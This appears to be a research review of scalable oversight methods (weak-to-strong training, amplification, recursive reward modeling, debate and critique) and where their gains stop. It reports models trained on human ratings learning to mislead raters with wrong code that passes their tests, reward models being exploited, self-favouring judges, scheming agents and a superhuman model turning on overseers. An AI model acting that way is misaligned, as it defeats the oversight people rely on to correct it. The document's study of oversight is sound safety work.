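# Bootstrapping Weak Overseers: How Weak Judges Are Used to Supervise Stronger AI, and Where the Gains Stop

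## What weak oversight is, and what it means to bootstrap it

Weak oversight is the supervision of an AI system by a person or model less capable than the system at the task. Developers shape today's language models largely by scoring their output, but the scores become less trustworthy as the output becomes harder to check. Bootstrapping is a proposed solution in which a weak overseer trains or checks a slightly more capable model, that model helps oversee a more capable one, and the process repeats. Its proponents hope that many small steps can extend oversight to systems that no person could supervise directly.

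### A rater with ten minutes

Suppose a computer science student has ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model solves a problem. The student can read it, run it and try a few tests, but cannot work through every case. The verdict is then used to train the model to write more programs like the ones the student approved.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment very close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a model on people's ratings. Live ratings cost too much to use in training, so the team imitated its raters with an automatic score. In a pilot, the raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the score rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The team then used a much fuller set, averaging 34 tests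 per problem, to check whether the program was actually correct.

After training, the raters' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They made more errors even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass whatever tests the raters wrote. The training signal was at fault, because when the team trained on the full tests instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors fooled people far less often.

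Mathematics now has the same problem on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written preprints on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A person checking one of these only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but somebody has to follow the argument in the rest. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 more had needed repairs.

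### Overseers, judges, teachers and students

An overseer is any person or model that checks, scores or labels another model's work. A judge is an overseer that gives verdicts or scores on finished answers, as the raters did. Ground truth means the correct answers, known independently of any overseer. In the programming experiment, it came from the 34 tests.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes how developers usually put a reward model between human raters and the assistant they are training. People compare several responses to the same query, and developers train the reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then train the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model is liable to repeat the raters' systematic errors. More generally, a model that supplies training labels or scores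 is called a teacher, and the model that learns from them is called a student.

Whether an overseer is weak depends on what they are overseeing. A competent programmer is a strong overseer of a ten-line function. But given a million lines of intricate code, the example Burns and colleagues use, the same programmer is a weak overseer who could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

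Scalable oversight is the general name for methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable system. The term's meaning has shifted. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it for the supervision of "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Hiring more raters helps when overseers lack time but does much less when they lack ability, which is the problem bootstrapping is meant to address.

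### Three ways to bootstrap

Bootstrapping means using the product of one round of supervision to oversee the next round, or to help its overseer. Three rather different loops fit this description.

One of them, which researchers call amplification, strengthens the overseer with assistants. One or more models summarise, criticise or divide up the work on a question, so that the overseer reaches a better verdict than it could have alone. Developers can then train a model to reproduce the assisted verdicts (distillation) and give that model to the overseer as the next assistant. Repeating this cycle is called iterated amplification. Giving overseers this kind of help is already routine in places. According to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), the mathematicians who graded that contest's proofs worked with AI-written summaries, and used the coding agent Codex for parts of the checking because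 there were so many submissions.

Amplification assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If so, an overseer can benefit even from an assistant that is often wrong. Bowman and colleagues tested this with difficult multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chat assistant. People who used the assistant scored about 10 points higher than it did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. (These figures exclude one participant from each group of five, who did better alone than the model did.) On the tasks OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, hired workers could evaluate answers well beyond the level they could write themselves. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike roughly estimates this gap at two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, the computation used in a model's initial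 training.

Checking is not always so easy, though. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge short assertions, lines of code that test whether a function's output is right. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally sure of both. Plain-language explanations, the kind of help an assistant would be expected to give, brought no overall benefit, and poor ones raised confidence. Similarly, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic improved verdicts only where it was a better classifier than the judge and the judge verified its claims.

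A chain instead passes labels up through a sequence of larger and larger models, which Burns and colleagues write as M₁ → M₂ → … → Mₙ. M₁ labels a set of examples, M₂ trains on those labels and then produces new labels for M₃, and so on. Each step trains a larger pretrained model that can serve as the next teacher, rather than improving the judgement of an existing overseer.

The chain depends on the assumption that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to elicit that knowledge, and imperfect labels may be enough. If the knowledge is missing, or if copying the teacher's mistakes is easier to learn, each model's errors carry over to the next. In their trials, a chain helped on chess puzzles,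 made little difference on language tasks and did nothing for reward models.

Finally, a judge can train on its own verdicts. The model scores a batch of answers, often its own, developers train it on the ones that scored well, and the updated model judges the next batch. Once started, the loop takes in new questions but no outside labels. The training changes both how the model writes answers and how it judges them. Of all the loops, this one needs the least human labour, but it is arguably the most vulnerable to the judge's errors, because it works only if those errors don't reinforce themselves.

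There are reasons to doubt that. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models acting as judges can recognise their own answers and rate them higher than other models' answers. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, tested a similar loop, in which a trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds produced no consistent improvement. The researchers suggest that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever pattern is most salient to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

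### The standard experiment and its yardstick

Nobody can yet test these loops on the systems they are meant for, and with such systems nobody would have the answer key. Burns and colleagues therefore moved the whole problem down the scale. A small model stands in for the human, a large model stands in for the superhuman system, and the researchers hold the correct answers throughout. The experiment has three steps:

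1. Train a small model on ground truth, then have it label examples that were not in its training data. This model is the teacher.
2. Train a large model on the teacher's labels alone. This model is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do under perfect supervision.

All three models then take the same test, which the researchers grade against ground truth. If the student is more accurate than its teacher, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred. The stand-in is imperfect, partly because today's models learned from text in which people had already demonstrated the skills being tested.

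The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Take a teacher that is right 60% of the time, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%. The gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, the student has closed 15 of them, and the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A student that merely matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. The same ratio can describe very different situations, as some invented figures make plain:

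| Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 80% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 78% | 79.5% | 80% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 75% | 95% | 15 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 57% | 80% | −3 | −0.15 |

In the second row, a PGR of 0.75 represents a gain of 1.5 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a single model's accuracy at that level is about 1.3 points, so the gain could be little more than luck. In a more extreme case, EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because the teacher, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1, leaving no gap to recover.

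PGR can also be negative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports students that did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. A PGR of 1 means only that the student matched the large model's own best performance, which in the first row would still leave one answer in five wrong.

PGR is also specific to a pair of models and a task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used PGR to score research by AI agents on two small models, chosen partly for the substantial gap between them. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. On new datasets, the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*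 (2026). But when the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

### One round, many rounds, and superhuman systems

People who discuss bootstrapping often conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a round of weak supervision helps: the student ends up better than its teacher, or the assisted overseer does better than the unassisted one. Burns and colleagues found the first in nearly all their settings and Bowman and colleagues found the second, so the claim is fairly well supported on tasks with known answers, with exceptions like the corrupted images.

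Even if one round improves accuracy, repeated rounds may not keep improving it. Suppose accuracy starts at 60% and each round closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 80%. Accuracy rises to 70%, 75%, 77.5% and then 78.75%. Every round helps, so anyone who examined a single round would report a success, but accuracy never passes 80% and the gains soon become too small to measure. This is a plateau, the point after which further rounds no longer raise accuracy against ground truth. Using a larger model in each round gives some protection against a plateau because each new model raises the ceiling, but the student can also fall further below its ceiling each time. Only an experiment that runs several rounds and checks each one against ground truth can distinguish these cases.

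The most ambitious claim is that repeated rounds produce reliable oversight of superhuman systems. Steady improvement on every known task would not establish this, because past a certain point there is no ground truth to check against. Leike, who helped develop the weak-to-strong approach, calls relying on it past that point a "leap of faith" and would rather not take it. Leike adds that a superhuman model would probably understand when its overseers were taking that leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to turn on them.

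Leike accordingly targets only models up to roughly four orders of magnitude of pretraining compute beyond human level, compared with more than ten for superintelligence. Those models would then do the research needed for the rest, though Leike allows that the task could prove too difficult even for them, or impossible. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, if one were found, would make bootstrapping possible on problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. As of October 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

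## Training each new overseer with help from the last

Someone who cannot judge a plan for a whole city's transit system may still be able to judge the cost estimate for one station. Amplification, the loop that strengthens an overseer with assistants, relies on this. Two 2018 proposals, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, turned the idea into training procedures. The first applies it to answering questions, and the second to judging work.

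### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train models on tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can demonstrate these tasks well enough to serve as a teacher, and the results of a policy may take years to appear. Their method has a person answer each question with help from several copies of the model in training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this combination of person and model as Amp(M), where M is the model. The loop runs as follows:

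1. Pick a question Q.
2. The person breaks Q into subquestions.
3. Copies of M answer the subquestions.
4. The person combines those answers into an answer to Q.
5. Train M to give that answer to Q directly, without the person or the subquestions.
6. Go back to step 1, with the improved M as the assistant.

Steps 2 to 4 are the amplification, and step 5 is the distillation. M starts out answering at random, so at first it gives the person no useful help and learns only to copy answers to questions the person can handle alone. Once M can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which M then learns to answer too. If all goes well, Amp(M) stays slightly more capable than M, and M keeps improving by learning from its answers.

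In theory, if every question splits into three, then after ten rounds one answer from M would do the work of a tree with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, questions at the bottom. Nobody has to build that tree, because each round splits questions only once. Christiano and colleagues describe the ideal end product as a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

The method needs a person because M has no external score to train against and has to learn value judgements from the way the person combines the subanswers. Comparing two transit plans, for example, requires deciding how much disruption a cheaper route would justify. People are slow, so the procedure also trains a second model to imitate the person's part, and that model generates M's training data.

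### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, extend ordinary training with a reward model to work that people cannot judge unaided. The recursive version uses each agent to help people judge the next one:

1. Train an agent A₁ by reward modeling on a task that people can judge unaided.
2. Have A₁ help people judge the work of a new agent, A₂, on a harder task.
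3. Train a reward model on these assisted judgements, and train A₂ to score well with it.
4. Repeat, with each agent Aₖ₋₁ helping people judge Aₖ.

To train an agent to write fantasy novels, people would have to read every draft in full, which would make feedback extremely expensive. Instead, AI assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, track character development and assess the prose, and a person could judge the novel from their reports. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants first.

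Like amplification, the scheme assumes that checking work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this is false for some tasks. For example, checking a bare answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as finding it. They argue that checking becomes easier again if the agent must also explain its answer.

The assistants' reports must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending follows from the rest of the plot, the reward will not depend on it, and the agent may write any ending. One suggested safeguard is to have one agent list what to check and another look for omissions, which resembles debate and critique.

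### The argument and its critics

Both procedures rest on the same three premises:

- A person with a model's help is more capable than the model they are training.
- Training on the assisted person's answers or judgements preserves that person's intentions.
- Hard tasks break down into parts that a weak overseer can judge.

If these conditions hold in every round and errors stay bounded, the conclusion follows as in a proof by induction. People and a trustworthy assistant train a slightly more capable trustworthy assistant, which helps train the next. Leike and colleagues draw this comparison but leave open whether errors accumulate.

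Some critics doubt that assistants can greatly extend what a person can do. Suppose a long relay of people works on a problem that requires a new method in advanced calculus. Each person has one day, which is enough time to learn some algebra. They can leave each other notes, but perhaps none of them will ever understand enough to see what the problem needs. Defenders accept that amplification cannot do better than a person with unlimited time to think, but they expect that level of ability to be good enough for the questions that matter.

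Christiano and colleagues also point out that each round needs only a small gain. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, the team still provides a useful training signal, even though organising people this way would be wasteful. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no conflicting interests. This is a good answer to the objection that such teams are inefficient, but it doesn't show that the gains continue. A team that is 10% better in one round might be 1% better in the next and no better after that.

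Another worry is that the person's intentions get lost along the way. If a thousand clerks each carry out one step of a long calculation without knowing whether it is for a bridge or a bomb, their decency has no effect on the result. A large tree of subquestions could have the same problem. Training can lose intentions too, because M only approximates the person it copies and may differ from them in ways that nobody can detect.

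This has already happened on a small scale with reward models. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained an agent to play an Atari game using a reward model that no longer received human feedback. As training went on, the reward model's score for the agent rose while the agent's actual score in the game collapsed.

Defenders of amplification agree that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole, and they don't count on perfect copying. They argue that an assisted person who is more capable than M can inspect M as well as teach it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version in which Amp(M) also oversees M whenever the training target changes. For reward models, Leike and colleagues recommend that people keep giving feedback throughout training so they can close loopholes as the agent finds them. But inspection helps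 only if the assisted person can see enough of how M works, and even the defenders consider that a hard, unsolved problem.

Amplification and its relatives assume that a task can be broken into parts that a single person can judge correctly. This premise has recently received the most detailed criticism. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers how people might judge whether a new AI system is safe. One part of that task is deciding how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the new one. This question is smaller than the original, but experts may still disagree about it, so a single person may not be able to judge it correctly.

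Putting the parts back together is also difficult. Ten studies that each suggest the system is safe provide much less reassurance if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption than if they are independent. Bowkis and colleagues find no existing method that handles this well. They still think breaking a task down is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true of safety research.

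### Five puzzles with known answers

The 2018 experiments were a test of whether the amplification loop could work at all. Christiano and colleagues chose five kinds of puzzle that a computer could check. In one of them, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where a given item ends up after, say, 13 shuffles. The question splits neatly:

1. Ask where the item is after six shuffles.
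2. Ask where an item in that position would be after six more.
3. Look up the effect of one last shuffle.

Each question about six shuffles splits into two about three shuffles, which the overseer can answer by looking up single shuffles. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network and working out a variable's value from a long series of definitions.

The team compared amplification with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed far less outside help, using between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

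Accuracy fell slightly at each step. The model was always a little less accurate than the assisted overseer it imitated. The assisted overseer was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than the model was on questions one level shallower, because each deeper question required several correct subanswers. On these puzzles, the losses were small enough for learning to continue.

The "person" in these experiments was a short computer program with the method for splitting each puzzle built in, and its lookups of basic facts always returned the right answer. The result is good evidence that the loop can be stable without an answer key, provided somebody knows how to break the task down. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments didn't test whether people can break down real problems.

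### Summaries of summaries

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once, so a simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then each group of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually three levels above the original passages.

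People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two model-written ones. At the upper levels, they read the model's summaries of the level below instead of the book, so the model's earlier work helped them supervise its later work. This bootstrapping also saved a lot of time, since reading and summarising a book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree.

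For the final test, the team took 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the others on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% a 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average.

The ratings for whole books were also well below the ratings for any individual level of the tree, because mistakes at every level ended up in the final summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, which in the context of the chapter is clearly an invitation to dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person working one level up would have seen the proposal in the summary and had no reason to question it.

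Other information was lost because it was spread too thinly across the book. Growing resentment between two characters might be a major theme of a novel, even if no single sign of it is important enough to include in the summary of a passage. A summary might also omit a clue in a mystery that only matters 200 pages later. Readers complained that many summaries missed the essence of the story, including one of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

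Surprisingly, more training on the upper levels didn't help. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary above them did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. For the largest model, the last round of training on the full tree made the summaries worse. More training on the lowest level, however, generally improved the summaries one level up.

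Wu and colleagues suggest several explanations. People agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so their feedback became noisier higher up the tree. Each round of training also changed the summaries that the next level received, so the model had to work with unfamiliar material. But the team had no good explanation for why the largest model got worse, and could not rule out chance or a bug.

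The experiment left out two parts of iterated amplification. A fixed program did the splitting, and the team never trained a model to summarise a whole book in one step, so they had no distilled assistant to start the next round with. Raters also had to judge each summary only against the text it was made from. Wu and colleagues think that letting raters consult the original book might have reduced the build-up of mistakes.

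### Newer tests of breaking tasks down

Models have improved enormously since GPT-3, and they can now do much of the splitting themselves. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 human raters and the model GPT-5-mini. The model broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People then answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The team tried this on 191 questions that the model had been least sure about. The effect varied enormously with the type of question:

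| Question set | Skill tested | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | +25 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic knowledge | +18 points |
| FACTS Search | Finding facts | +10 points |
| Three sets on deception | Spotting deceptive behaviour | 0 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | −41.7 points |

The individual figures are rough because the subset included only a tenth of most question sets, or about 15 questions for GPQA Diamond. The largest gain, on QuALITY, is also weak evidence for human oversight, because the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people and so probably did most of the work itself.

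The failure on deception is more informative. When the model was given a conversation about gardening and asked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously, it produced subtasks about gardening. None of them were about deception, so people could have answered them all correctly without learning anything about whether the AI was deceptive. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2018 that an overseer must not leave out any aspect of the task, and this split left out the aspect the overseers were supposed to judge.

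This setup reverses the roles in iterated amplification, where a person splits the question and combines the answers, and the model answers the parts. A person might well have remembered to ask about deception. But the long-term proposal includes having models do more of the splitting, since Christiano and colleagues expect a sufficiently sophisticated model to take over choosing even the subquestions.

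Across the full test of 952 questions, the best combination of people and model using these subtasks was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Its raters were members of the public, and experts might have done better on the science questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) concludes that it "remains open" which tasks are worth breaking down and how to keep the purpose of the oversight in view.

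Another option is to keep the task whole and divide the checking among specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes this for problems that are hard to break down and that no single expert can check in full. Specialists supply complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. These labels contain less information than a full verdict, but a specialist can give them without understanding the whole problem.

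### The place of bootstrapping in laboratory plans

Despite this mixed record, AI companies have made assisted oversight an important part of their safety plans. In one of the most detailed plans, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human ability, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap between system and overseer grows. They therefore plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems, which they call amplified oversight. This is the first step in their approach to misalignment, meaning AI that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Developers would use the improved oversight to train the model, and then work out which situations the training needs to cover.

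The plan relies on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that gradual increases in computing power and research effort should not produce sudden large jumps in general ability. Bootstrapping needs something similar, because an assistant can help with a slightly more capable successor but perhaps not with a vastly more capable one. Progress may still be very fast in calendar time. In case training produces a misaligned model anyway, the plan includes a second line of defence, such as monitoring and limits on what a system can access. The plan covers systems up to roughly the level of the top 1% of skilled adults and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

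A more ambitious plan would also use AI to do the safety research. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a version based on proposals by Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. Agent 0 helps researchers establish that Agent 1 is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Agent 1 then does the same for Agent 2, and so on. People gradually hand over more of the research, until their role resembles a funding body's when it assesses the results of a grant.

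This plan requires an honest Agent 0, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could fail even with one. If agents learn from human approval, the mistakes that remain in their research will tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such mistakes. Here, the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system that everyone had believed to be safe.

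Critics also doubt that companies would carry out these plans when the time came. AI companies already employ many people who could do safety research, but most of their researchers work on making models more capable. Critics see little reason to expect this to change once the researchers are AI systems. If a rival is only a few months behind, a company will have the same reason to put safety second that it has today.

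One reply is that the share need not change. A company that devotes 5% of its research to safety could continue to do so, and the work would speed up as the AI systems doing it improved. That might be enough if capabilities and safety research speed up together, and safety could gain ground if a shortage of computing power slows capabilities research more. But if each new model makes oversight harder by more than the improved assistants can offset, safety research with a constant share will fall further behind each time.

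## Debate and critique as aids to a weak judge

Amplification works only if the assistants make the overseer's verdicts more accurate. Researchers usually test this one round at a time. They give a weak judge an answer from a stronger model and some form of help, then count how often the judge is right.

Models usually help a weak judge in one of three ways. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer and the judge decides whether they are real. In consultancy, a single copy argues for one answer with no opponent. Consultancy is mainly a baseline, because it resembles ordinary training on human ratings, where raters see a model's answer and explanation but no opposing argument.

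### Why an opponent might help

Suppose a dishonest debater gives a false total for an invoice with 1,000 lines, and the judge has time to check only one line. The honest debater asks the dishonest one for a subtotal for each half. If the total is false, either the subtotals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is also false. The honest debater picks a false subtotal, asks for the subtotals of its two halves, and so on. After about ten rounds, only one line is in dispute, and the judge settles the debate by looking it up.

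Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that if two equally capable debaters trained against each other for long enough, telling the truth would become the best strategy for both. A consultant has no such incentive, because no opponent is looking for its false claims. The theory covers only debaters that have finished this training, but most experiments use ready-made models that are simply told to debate.

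### When the debaters know more than the judge

The main early test came from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used nine sets of two-answer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was a weak baseline. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believed it would have been right only half the time.

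A judge answering alone was harder to beat, and whether debate did so depended on what the judge could see. In the reading tasks, only the debaters had the article, which they quoted, and every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than without it. The judges did better still when they were given the article itself. In the text tasks where everyone had the same information, such as mathematics and logic, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no clear gain, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than alone. Debate may have helped with the reading tasks mostly because it gave the judges quotations from the article.

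Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it preferred, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task. When no opponent argued against the model, judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led judges to reject far more of its wrong answers, but also a few more of its right ones.

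### A critic and an answer in plain view

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate under harder conditions, because the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, and another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree. Consultancy is the same without the critic. Neither method makes a model defend an answer it would not have chosen.

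The study used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify correct solutions and how well they identify incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The table gives the gains in points, where one point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The last column compares a judge who sees the solution and the critic's opening verdict with one who sees only the solution.

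| Debater | Judge | Task | Debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The first three gains are large, although the two for puzzles are imprecise because there were so few puzzles. The last two pairings had no detectable gain, though the study could have missed an effect of 3 to 5 points.

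Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The critic could give them something definite to check, such as an input that made a program fail. Approving a wrong solution is the more important error to prevent in training, since it teaches the model to produce similar solutions, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Using a second consultant in place of a critic made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

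In the pairings where debate failed, the critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges did less checking of their own when they had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The judges that benefited from debate still did their own checking in at least 88% of such verdicts with a critic. Five pairings are too few to separate these two causes from each other or from differences in general ability.

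Amplification assumes that checking is easier than producing, and this held in all five pairings. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems but scored 76% to 91% when checking solutions. Debate still had no effect in two of the pairings, so a stronger requirement is needed, which is that the assistant be better at checking than the judge already is.

The critic also seems to limit how far the judge can improve. In the three successful pairings, judges with a critic ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a copy of the 122B debater, the score with debate stayed at about 0.84. The score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, so the gain from debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt for the original judge also reduced the gain, to 7.3 points.

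### Weak critics for a strong model

The weak model can also be the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The weak model gives no verdict and doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself. Pointing out a condition that the strong model overlooked may be enough.

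They tried this with two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 3.8 billion. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. With one attempt per question, criticism raised accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a gain of about three questions.

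To find out how much the quality of the criticism mattered, the team also reused a single critique for all 16 attempts at a question. They chose it at random, or because it had previously turned a wrong answer right (helpful) or a right answer wrong (harmful), where such a critique existed. The figures are the share of questions that the strong model got right at least once in 16 attempts:

| Criticism | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
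|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Harmful critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Random critique, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| New critique for each attempt | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Helpful critique, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |

Harmful critiques eliminated the gain on GPQA Diamond. On IFEval, about 10 of the 13 points remained even with harmful critiques, so much of that improvement may have come from a second try at the answer. The experiment did not include a condition in which the strong model revised its answer without any criticism, which would have settled this question.

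Jin and colleagues then trained strong models on the critiques. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. The model learned to answer without a critique as it would have with one, and the weak critic then critiqued its new answers. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.1% in the first eight training steps. It then dipped, and after 18 more steps it was only 68.7%. In a separate experiment with smaller Qwen models, accuracy on 121 other GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the training data, but fell back to 39.3% after ten.

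Using the filter requires knowing which revised answers are correct, so the experiment is good evidence that weak critics produce some useful criticism, but not that a weak overseer could identify it. Such an overseer also could not tell that training should have stopped after the sixth pass.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

Assistance can also fail because of judges' prior beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, subjects most of them knew little about. The participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

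In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, a little like a one-round debate. After the discussion, participants were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Reading both arguments had no significant overall benefit. It helped on the questions the AI had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

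In the second, 106 paid freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a GPT-4 list of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. More worryingly, the research made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They may have treated evidence for any part of the answer as evidence for its conclusion. Ten other people researched the questions without any AI and also averaged 73%, and the best two of them beat all 106 assisted participants.

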